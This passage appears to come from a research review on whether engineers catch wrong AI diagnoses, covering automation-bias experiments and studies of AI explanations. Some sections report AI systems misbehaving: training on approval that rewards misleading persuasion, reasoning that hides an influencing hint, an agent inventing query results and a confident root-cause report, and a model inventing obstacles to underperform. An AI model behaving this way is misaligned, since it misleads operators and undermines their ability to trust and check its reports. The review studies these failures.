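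Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information intentionally, because human raters often cannot check everything either. That is true of some raters, but the original paper presented the training as standard practice and did not mention the missing text. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that training rewards persuasion when whoever gives the reward cannot check the answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

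The narrower claim could apply to diagnostic assistants. An engineer who approves a diagnosis after reading only the summary has about as much information as the reward model that wasn't given the passage. A rating given after the repair, when the engineer knows what the fault was, would be better training data. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

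### Requests for advice

The way a person phrases a request also affects how much doubt appears in the answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) presents six business scenarios in which two things occurred together but the data could not show that one caused the other. In one, companies that had adopted AI spent 15% less on labour, but they may also have differed from other companies in size and industry.

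Four models received each scenario in two versions, ten times each, for 480 responses in total. In the academic version, the user asked the model to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships". In the practical version, the user asked for advice to present at a management meeting. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific weakness in the evidence, such as another factor that could explain the result. In a second experiment, Okumura collected new answers to the practical version and followed each with one request: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

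| Cautious responses | Academic version | Practical version | New practical answers, after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Nearly all the cautious responses in the practical version came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. In the other five scenarios, the user wanted help with a proposal or an explanation, and only one of the 200 responses was cautious. Okumura noticed this division only after seeing the results.

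Okumura suggests that models learn a habit of helpfulness that displaces honesty about causes, but the experiment does not establish this. The academic version and the follow-up both explicitly mention causal relationships, so the models may simply discuss causality when someone brings it up. The evidence was also inadequate in all six scenarios, so a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly. The prompts were in Japanese, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the responses, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of the scores by hand and agreed with 90% of them.

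The models could clearly identify the weaknesses in the evidence, but they left them out when asked for something to act on, which is what someone dealing with an outage at two in the morning will ask for. In the checkout failure, asking "How do I fix this?" invites a rollback command, whereas asking "Does the evidence show that the release caused the errors?" might have prompted the assistant to mention that it had checked nothing else. This is a guess, because Okumura did not test requests of this kind on telemetry.

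### Whether the explanation describes the reasoning

An operator can judge a diagnosis by the reasoning that comes with it only if that reasoning is faithful, meaning that it describes what led the model to its answer.

To test whether a model's explanation omits something that influenced its answer, researchers often plant a hint in the question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B and its explanation never mentions the professor, the explanation has left out an influence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports such a test on 12 open models that write out their thinking before they answer. A keyword search found the hint in 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Keyword searches are crude, and a short answer has less room for such details. Still, someone who reads only the answer will often not find out about the hint.

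Operators also give hints, as the person who reported the Volvo truck incident did. An assistant can support an operator's theory with genuine log entries and leave out of its report that the theory came from the operator. The operator would then take the report as independent confirmation.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. Generating more explanations for the same question made it much more likely that at least one would mention the hint when it was a professor's opinion, but made little difference when it was metadata or black squares. If the omissions were random, one would expect mentions of each type of hint to increase at similar rates.

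*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model could not reach its answer without it. It also cites work showing that a model can keep writing long after it has settled on an answer, when the reasoning no longer affects that answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which models built to reason before answering were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though it used only one type of hint.

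A model's early steps in a diagnosis probably affect its answer, because it has no information about the state of a database until it queries it. Once it has settled on a cause, further steps may change nothing. This would fit the Redis case from the 48,000 simulated investigations, where a query contradicted the model's hypothesis but the model kept it in the final answer. A long list of checks is therefore weak evidence that the results could have changed the assistant's diagnosis.

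### Missing data and invented results

A model with no data can still produce a full report. In *Knowledge Graph as context for LLMs* (2026), an engineer at Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software, describes forgetting to connect an agent's query tools before a test. The agent had been asked about a rise in 401 errors, which a service returns when it rejects a request without a valid login. It announced a "deep investigation", wrote out its queries, and then made up the results, including a table of measurements. It ended with a confident, well-structured root cause analysis. This was one accidental run on an older model, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

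The behaviour is easier to understand because the model only writes the query, and other software supplies the result. With no software to answer, the model kept writing, and a result normally follows a query. The engineer's explanation is that admitting ignorance seems like failure to the model. The post gives no evidence for this, although scoring that rewards guesses over "I don't know" could well have that effect.

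The agent misreported its work by describing an investigation that had not taken place. Misreporting need not involve any intention to deceive, and it is not limited to missing data. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had invented obstacles in its work. A company can catch queries invented by a diagnostic assistant by comparing the assistant's report with the company's own record of the queries that ran, which would have been empty in the Grafana case.

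An honest error leaves no such discrepancy. Grafana Labs also replayed one of its own incidents 16 times, using Claude Opus 4.8 with working tools. A customer had begun putting whole blocks of data into a field that the log search system indexes, and the number of distinct values rose from about 2,700 a day to more than 86,000. The index no longer fit in memory. The servers holding it crashed and restarted roughly every 48 minutes, and users' searches slowed down. The bloated index also made the customer's own searches slow and resource-intensive, and those searches stood out most in the telemetry when the alert went off.

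In 10 of the 16 runs, the agent blamed those searches and concluded that the system was recovering and needed no repair. Only one run found the real cause. The searches really were slow, so an operator who checked the evidence would have found it accurate. Asking the agent again would not have helped much either, because the most common answer was wrong. A confidence score based on agreement between runs, like the one Nakkiran and colleagues used, would have been highest for that answer.

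The agent found the cause in 15 of 16 runs when it had access to Grafana's Knowledge Graph, a map of how the services depend on one another. Grafana sells this product and had picked an incident that should suit it. In a second incident, the decisive evidence was a single log line that the map did not contain. The agent found the cause in 8 of 16 runs with the map and 7 of 16 without it, and every failed run missed that line.

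## Do trained operators notice when an automated diagnosis is wrong?

Trained people can catch a wrong diagnosis by comparing it with the system's own data, but they often fail to. In most laboratory tests, between a fifth and three quarters of participants followed the first wrong diagnosis from an automated aid, even though the researchers had warned them that the aid could be wrong and the data that contradicted it was a few mouse clicks away.

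The most direct tests come from experiments in simulated process control. The aids in these experiments were much simpler than a language model. They named a fault and sometimes listed what to do about it, but gave little or no reasoning. The results therefore show how people respond to a diagnosis with little or no explanation, and don't show how a persuasive explanation would change that response.

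### A wrong diagnosis after eighteen right ones

For *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students in Berlin to run AutoCAMS, a simulation of the system that keeps the air breathable in a space capsule. The system normally runs by itself. When a valve blocks or leaks, or a sensor fails, a red alarm comes on, and the operator has to work out which of nine faults has occurred and order the right repair. The repair takes a minute, during which the operator controls the affected part by hand. If the operator orders the wrong repair, the alarm stays red. The operator also has to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appears.

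The students spent four and a half hours learning the system, and all of them passed a test on its faults. On another day, 14 of them ran it without help. The other 42 had an aid that displayed a diagnosis with each alarm. For one group of 14, the aid did nothing else. For another group, it also listed the steps to take. For the last group, it carried out those steps once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers told all 42 that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

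AutoCAMS hides each reading until the operator clicks on it, then shows it for ten seconds. Most faults take two to four readings to confirm, though the hardest also require the operator to change something and watch the effect. The software logged every click, so the researchers knew which readings each person had opened before acting.

The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly. Its next diagnosis was wrong.

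| | Correct diagnoses of the 18 ordinary faults | People who got the last fault wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 91% | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis only | about 100% | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of steps | about 100% | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, with steps carried out on confirmation | about 100% | 5 of 14 |

In an opening period without the aid, the three groups that later used it diagnosed 81% to 86% of faults correctly. When the aid was right, they made almost no mistakes, worked faster and found the job less demanding. But 18 of the 42 followed its wrong diagnosis, though nearly everyone working alone identified that fault. The number who followed it differed by only one or two people between the three versions of the aid, too few to mean anything.

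These figures give a rough idea of how accurate an aid must be to help. People with the aid got nearly everything right when it was right, and at most 57% right when it was wrong, compared with 91% for people working alone. At those rates, the aid improves overall accuracy only if at least 79% of its diagnoses are correct. The best scores are above that threshold on some current benchmarks and below it on others. The threshold for a real outage could be quite different. People who often saw wrong diagnoses would probably check more carefully, and engineers looking for a failure among hundreds of services would not get 91% right alone, so even a fairly poor assistant might help.

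Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. They let people get used to an aid that was always right, then either took it away or made it give wrong advice. Losing the aid slowed people down and made them somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. An assistant that stops working during an outage may therefore do less damage than one that keeps working but misidentifies the faulty component.

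Students who used the Berlin version that carried out the repair accepted diagnoses in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other two versions, although all three gave the same diagnoses. On the hardest faults, they usually opened the readings but tended to skip changing something and watching the result. When the researchers removed the aid for a final period, these students were the only ones who had not become better at stabilising the system by hand, though their ability to diagnose faults had not suffered. Operators might also confirm diagnoses faster at a company that lets an assistant carry out repairs itself, but the students in the experiment did not accept more wrong diagnoses.

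### Three routes to the same mistake

Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven hadn't checked it, but 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

The click log shows that people who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had with the 18 correct diagnoses, presumably because something seemed odd to them. Those who missed it spent the same time as usual.

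In a second experiment, with 88 new students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each person had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked which fault the aid had named, which readings the person had opened and how those readings compared. Eleven people had accepted the diagnosis, and they had reached that decision in three different ways.

Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. This is the ordinary form of automation bias.

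Four participants had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the reading on their screens was much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared, although the log showed that he had opened both. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing" and liken it to inattentional blindness, where people miss something they are looking at.

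The last person had opened all the readings, reported the contradiction correctly and followed the aid anyway. He could not clearly explain why. This is what people usually mean by trusting the machine over the evidence, and it accounted for one case in eleven.

Four people are limited evidence for a new kind of error, and someone who has just accepted a diagnosis might see the low reading and then misremember it in a way that fits. But only four of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling their readings, so the questions were not simply too hard. The timing in the first experiment is also consistent with people never having noticed the conflict. Manzey and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which pilots in a simulator looked at the display showing their flight computer's mode and still got the mode wrong.

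In the checkout failure, this would mean that an operator opens the account service's graph, closes it and remembers a flat line. A company that records which evidence its engineers open would count that as a completed check, and it would also satisfy a rule that the operator must open the graph before the rollback button works.

### What one earlier failure does

The second experiment also tested whether people become more careful once they have seen the aid fail. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report in *Misuse of automation* that people practised for about four hours, then had to pass a 45-minute practical test on another day before they could take part. Everyone used the version of the aid that carried out repairs, and everyone heard the same warning to check it.

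The first diagnosis of the session was wrong for half the students and correct for the rest. All of them then worked through 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one that the researchers were studying.

| Followed the wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had never seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Had seen one wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

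One bad experience did more than the warning had, but a longer run of good diagnoses did not make people significantly more likely to accept the bad one. Manzey and colleagues had expected it to, because they thought each correct diagnosis would raise trust and make the next check seem less worthwhile. Two hours may be too short for that to develop. A student who has accepted twenty correct diagnoses in an afternoon is in a different position from an engineer who has accepted a hundred over a year.

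People who had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis kept checking its diagnoses more thoroughly, even after their trust in it had recovered. Their trust ratings fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Throughout the session, they opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for people who had not seen a failure. The extra checking took no measurable extra time. A survey of trust towards the end of the session would have missed most of the difference between the two groups.

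Only 20% of the inexperienced students followed the wrong diagnosis here, compared with 43% in the first experiment. The reason is unclear, though the longer preparation and the practical test may have helped. The size of the difference suggests that none of these percentages can be taken as the general rate at which operators accept wrong diagnoses.

### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

An aid can also fail by raising no alarm, and people who rely on it may then overlook the fault. Researchers call this an omission error. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether seeing an aid miss faults also makes people more careful about its diagnoses. They analysed data from 23 students who used an earlier version of AutoCAMS. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half of the students and none for the others. All the students had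 been told that the aid could fail.

In the test that followed, the aid missed the tenth fault. Only 18% of the students who had experienced missed alarms in training overlooked it, compared with 80% of the others. When the aid missed the thirteenth fault, the groups were about equal, because the others had learned that the aid could miss faults.

The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth fault, and 74% of the students followed it. The proportion was nearly the same in both groups, but this comparison is weaker than it appears because every student had already worked through two missed alarms during the test. They all had good reason to think the aid unreliable, yet most still accepted its diagnosis. Four in five of those who accepted it had not opened all the relevant readings.

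The students seem to have judged the alarms and the diagnoses separately. Bahner and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely between alarms. This is reasonable, since an aid can be good at one job and bad at another. But it means operators may have a general impression that an aid is unreliable and still not check it when they need to.

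Language-model assistants can fail in many more ways. An engineer who once caught an assistant citing a nonexistent log message might well learn to open the cited logs. Doing so would not reveal the error in the checkout diagnosis, where every citation is genuine. No AutoCAMS experiment tests whether caution carries over between kinds of wrong diagnosis, but the result for missed alarms suggests that it may not.

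### Working at night

Outages often happen at night, when operators may be tired. In a study by the Berlin laboratory, tired students were, surprisingly, less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. The laboratory had 32 students run AutoCAMS in two sessions a week apart, one by day and one from four to eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The only wrong diagnosis came near the end of the second session, which was by day for half of the students and at night for the rest. Of the 16 students who saw it at night, 1 followed it, compared with 7 of the 16 who saw it by day.

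The tired students checked more, opening 97% of the necessary readings at night compared with 92% by day, and they took about three seconds longer over each diagnosis. The researchers suggest that people who know they are tired compensate by taking fewer risks, and that checking may also have helped the students stay awake. With the extra checking, the students found the work more effortful and became slower at the icon task. Those with the aid that carried out repairs also had more trouble at night when they had to diagnose faults without it again.

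This is one small experiment, and a real outage differs in important ways. The students had only a few faults an hour to deal with, so they had more time to check. An engineer in a serious outage also has customers, colleagues and managers asking for news. And someone just woken by an alert may not compensate for fatigue like someone who feels tired after staying up all night. Still, the result counts against the assumption that night-time diagnoses go unchecked because people are tired.

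### Pilots and other professionals

Aviation provides the best evidence that the explanation isn't just that students lack a professional's habits. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed to report a problem or reported one that wasn't there.

In one such test, pilots received a false message about an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all of them shut down the engine based on the message, even though they had been reminded of five other indicators of a fire.

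Some of this could be good judgement. Ignoring a real fire may be much worse than shutting down a healthy engine, and an operator who rolls back a release without checking may be making a similar trade-off. But Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never been present, which suggests that those pilots had not knowingly acted on the message alone. Three of the Berlin students similarly recalled a normal nitrogen flow. These false memories are a reason to be careful with an engineer's own account of what they checked during an outage.

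Experience does not clearly protect people. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophy paper, notes that the more experienced pilots in the same pilot study were more prone to omission errors. The paper also describes how American Patriot missile crews fired on two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing three people. The operators followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

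Pilots have also accepted a wrong diagnosis that their own senses contradicted. Manzey and colleagues describe a simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder in which an aid told pilots whether ice was forming on the wings or on the tail. Pilots with the aid handled the ice better than pilots without one when the aid was right, but worse when it was wrong, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended actions. The Berlin experiment found no such difference, but with 14 people in each group it could have missed one.

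Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, argues that many if not most errors of judgement in electronic cockpits are failures to notice one indicator that doesn't fit with the rest. In an Airbus crash near Strasbourg, the crew apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and entered "–33". The flight computer was in a different mode and treated this as 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft flew into a mountain. The display showed the number the crew expected, but in the wrong mode.

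An engineer reading telemetry is in a similar position. A wrong diagnosis usually fits most of the graphs on the screen, because the assistant chose it to fit the evidence it had collected, and the engineer has to notice the one graph that doesn't fit.

### Why people can keep making the mistake

Skitka's experiments suggest that people keep following wrong advice from an automated aid, even though a single failure makes them much more careful. In one experiment, students flew a simple simulated aircraft with an aid that told them which buttons to press. The aid gave six wrong directives in 100 events. The students knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. On average they still followed 3.9 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

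Participants underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its directives were correct when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to follow more of its wrong directives (correlation 0.66).

Training may explain part of the difference from the Berlin results, since Skitka's students had only a short introduction and two five-minute practice flights. They were also busy steering throughout. Feedback probably matters too.

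In AutoCAMS, the alarm stays red after a wrong repair, so people soon find out that the aid's diagnosis was wrong. Skitka describes no comparable signal in the flight task. Operators of real systems often get poor feedback too. In the checkout failure, if the reporting job happened to end just after the useless rollback, the rollback would seem to have fixed the problem.

### What students in a laboratory cannot show

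Engineering students are a fair stand-in for newly trained control-room staff, and AutoCAMS takes hours to learn. But the samples are small. In a group of 14, each person accounts for about seven percentage points, and the night-time result is based on 32 people. Most of the AutoCAMS evidence also comes from one laboratory.

Manzey and colleagues note that habits that take months or years to form at work had to form within hours in their experiments. Drawing on twenty years of realistic process-control simulations, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more generally that models of how people interact with automation predict much about complex workplaces.

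It is hard to know whether on-call engineers would do better or worse than the students. The students had nine possible faults to consider, and their readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. An engineer may have thousands of graphs, with no single one that confirms or rules out a diagnosis, so errors should be harder to catch. But engineers who have used an assistant for a while will usually have seen it fail, and many will know their system far better than a student can after a day.

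### Training operators

Telling people to be careful achieves little. Skitka told one group of students that they could verify the aid's directives and another that they must. Requiring verification made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each directive or adding a second crew member. Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, varied their instructions to make people more or less attentive, and found few differences when the aid first failed.

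Mosier and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Teaching people about over-reliance worked better. Skitka told some students that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, and described the errors that result. These students followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.8 after the ordinary instructions. This is a worthwhile improvement for a few minutes' teaching, though the students still followed more than two in five of the wrong directives.

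Letting people experience a wrong diagnosis has the strongest support, given the drop from 20% to 5% in Berlin. A software company could do this by replaying past incidents with known causes, using diagnoses that its own assistant got wrong. Trainees would decide what to do and then find out what really happened. The missed-alarm experiment suggests that practising with the assistant unavailable would not be enough. The exercises should probably include several kinds of wrong diagnosis, especially ones with accurate evidence, and enough correct ones that trainees do not learn to reject everything.

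Such exercises could also help trainees who look at a reading without taking it in. Trainees could write down what a graph should show if the diagnosis is right, then open it and write down what it does show. Someone who expects normal nitrogen flow and has to copy out a low number has a better chance of noticing the difference. This suggestion is untested. Nobody has measured how long the benefit of seeing an aid fail lasts beyond a single session.

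## Does an explanation make a wrong answer easier or harder to catch?

A written explanation tends to make people more willing to accept an AI's answer, often even when the answer is wrong. But it helps them catch a mistake when they can quickly check the reasoning against something in front of them or something they already know.

The AutoCAMS experiments cannot separate the effect of a diagnosis from the effect of its explanation. Other experiments do this by showing people similar AI answers and varying the explanation. Most use medical cases or everyday puzzles, because the researchers have to know the right answer in advance.

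### Persuasion and the cost of checking

People who can't judge an answer directly tend to judge whoever gave it. A colleague who can explain in detail why the database failed probably knows more than one who can't, because a detailed false account is hard to invent and easy to expose. But a language model can write a fluent account of the wrong cause as easily as of the right one. Readers who take its explanation as a sign of competence will accept more right and wrong answers alike, and better writing will make the wrong ones more dangerous.

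A rival account attributes overreliance to the effort of checking rather than to any special gullibility. Checking a bare answer often means solving the whole problem again, and then the AI has saved no time, so people take the answer on trust. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2023 argument by Vasconcelos and colleagues that explanations reduce overreliance if they make the AI's advice easier to verify. On this view, an explanation fails when reading it critically is as much work as doing the task.

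Both accounts can be true at once, as a rough calculation shows. For an operator who wants to lose as little time as possible, a check is worth making if:

time the check takes < chance the diagnosis is wrong × chance the check would reveal it × time a wrong repair would waste

Suppose the operator in the checkout failure thinks there is a 20% chance that the diagnosis is wrong, a wrong rollback would waste 30 minutes, and a check would certainly reveal the mistake. The check is then worth up to six minutes. If it means investigating the outage from scratch for 15 minutes, the operator will roll back without it. A persuasive explanation might lower the operator's estimate to 5%, which makes the check worth only a minute and a half, so the operator would skip even a two-minute check. But an explanation that directed the operator to the account service's graph might shorten the check to one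 minute, which is worth it at either estimate.

### Moles, rashes and fluent reasons

The best evidence that explanations persuade people comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In the study, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each was a melanoma or harmless. An image classifier also gave an answer for each photograph, and it was right for ten and wrong for two.

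Everyone saw the classifier's answer and its confidence. Some people saw only that, while others also saw a heat map of the important parts of the image, a set of similar images with the same label, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, wrote the explanations. It was given the classifier's diagnosis and supplied reasons for it.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
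|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations helped people most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. The extra harm from wrong answers, compared with showing only the AI's confidence, was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.035). Because the AI was usually right, people who saw written explanations still gained the most overall, at 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for those who saw only its confidence.

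Whether written explanations do more good than harm depends on the AI's accuracy. If the changes in the table were the same at any accuracy, explanations would do better than confidence alone only when the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. The leading model on ITBench-AA is just below this threshold. The true threshold may be lower, because people would presumably rely less on an AI that was wrong so often.

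The wrong explanations usually described features that were in the photograph. In one example, the classifier had labelled an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the explanation was that its two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a sign of melanoma, but many harmless moles are asymmetric too. The evidence for the checkout diagnosis was equally ambiguous.

Vague explanations were no less convincing than specific ones. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness, and when the AI was right, written text had its most noticeable advantage over heat maps and similar images among the low-rated ones. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, which gives the reader little to check. Xu and colleagues warn that their instructions to GPT-4V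 may have encouraged a confident tone, so some of the effect could come from the tone rather than the reasons.

In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong AI answers barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with the answers. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced readers treat it as part of the evidence.

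This is plausible, but the experiment only weakly supports it. Without the AI, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would also count as unaffected. Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were right only when the AI was right. They call such people deferential, but someone who doesn't know the diseases would show the same pattern.

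Written explanations had one clear benefit for the physicians, which was to make their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without any AI. Accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and 25.8 points with the AI's answer alone, but the difference could be due to chance. The protection also seems to depend on physicians forming their own answer first, since those who saw the AI's answer before giving their own became more deferential, especially with written explanations.

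### Explanations that exposed the fault

An explanation can show that an AI reached its answer for a bad reason, but readers may still fail to act on that information. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested this with biased AI models. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 participants saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not.

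Clinicians were 4.4 points more accurate with an ordinary model and explanations than without AI. With a biased model, their accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce the drop, even though they revealed the bias. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the explanations highlighted the AI's reliance on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

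The result suggests that showing the AI's evidence is not enough for people to catch a wrong answer. It doesn't show that explanations make wrong answers more persuasive, since the clinicians did no worse with them. A highlighted patch of bone shows a clinician which part of the image the model used. The clinician still has to notice that this is the wrong part, conclude that the prediction is worthless and diagnose the patient unaided, so the explanation saves very little work. Similarly, some of the AutoCAMS students had the contradicting reading on their screens but did not take it in.

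In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both whether explanations persuade people and whether they help those same people check an AI's answers. The 200 online participants judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. They guessed first, saw an AI's answer and could then change their minds. About half also saw how much each feature of the car, such as its age, had contributed to the AI's answer. The AI was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its input so that it was right only half the time.

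Harmful changes, in which a participant abandoned a correct guess for the AI's wrong answer, happened about once per participant. After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome. A statistical model divided the association between perceived transparency and harmful changes into several paths. The direct path linked transparency to fewer harmful changes, with a coefficient of −0.26. But people who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible, and these two paths together had a coefficient of +0.43. Overall, greater perceived transparency was associated with more harmful changes, with a total coefficient of +0.17.

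Those coefficients are much less reliable than they look. The experiment randomized only the explanation, which had little measurable effect on harmful changes (the correlation was 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200). The paths depend on ratings that people gave afterwards, and someone who had just followed the AI eight times might well describe it as competent and clear to make sense of having done so. The proposed mechanism is reasonable, and Skitka's finding about responsibility is consistent with it, but this experiment doesn't establish that explanations caused more mistakes.

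### Problems whose answers people can check

Explanations help more when the reader has all the information needed to test the argument. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, each with a short passage that contains all the relevant facts.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed with correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
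|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the language model's explanations made people more likely both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones. Persuasion alone would have produced only the first change. The percentages imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people who saw its explanations did better than the AI alone, while people who saw only its answers did worse. Those who saw explanations still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

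Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes of varying complexity. They found that explanations reduced overreliance on the AI in the harder mazes, provided that the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify. Mazes suit the theory because a large one takes a long time to solve, but anyone can see at once that a route running through a wall is wrong.

Many real problems are hard in another way, because several answers look plausible and more effort does not show which is right. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied such problems in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. Their 200 participants read short biographies and guessed whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI gave its guess, and for about half the participants it also highlighted the words that counted most for and against that guess.

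The researchers picked 14 biographies that the AI got wrong and had participants classify some of them without help. They used the amount of agreement to calculate difficulty:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, and 0.2 is the lowest that share can be with five options. If everyone chooses the same profession, the difficulty is 0, and if 60% do, it is 0.5. The biographies' difficulty ranged from 0.1 to 0.66.

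When participants saw the AI's wrong guesses, the highlighted words reduced overreliance on easy biographies. The benefit disappeared as the biographies became harder, and on the hardest ones the highlights may have increased overreliance. Zhang and colleagues had expected no effect on easy biographies, since people could classify those without the AI. The pattern is probably because someone who already recognises a psychologist can see that the AI relied on the wrong word, while someone unsure whether the person is a physician or a surgeon may choose based on the highlighted word.

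The maze explanations made answers faster to check. The highlights also pointed people to the relevant words, but in a hard case, reading those words was unlikely to reveal the mistake. This difference accounts for many of the mixed results. In the skin experiment, for example, lay participants could confirm that a mole was lopsided but couldn't tell whether it was lopsided enough to matter.

Theories about the effort of checking also predict that wrong explanations with visible flaws will do less harm. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) supports this. It found that explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, including on its wrong answers, but that inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce this overreliance. Readers don't need special knowledge to notice that two sentences contradict each other.

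### Experts doing their own work

One could object that most of these participants had no reason to care. Zhang and colleagues paid a bonus of one penny for each correct answer, so almost no check was worth the effort. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) make this objection systematically in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. Of the studies they collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more gave experts a task unlike anything in their jobs. Evidence of bias was much weaker in the studies that gave experts a realistic task, which included all four that found none.

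The pattern makes sense, but it rests on very few studies. Ziadeh and Knoche's survey also counts them inconsistently, giving nine in total but ten when sorted by participants. A study that finds no bias in a small group of experts may have missed it.

Experts do make mistakes in larger experiments. Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians on conditions they treat at work, and a biased AI still lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11 percentage points. However, the clinicians were reading about patients on a screen, so a wrong diagnosis would not have harmed anyone.

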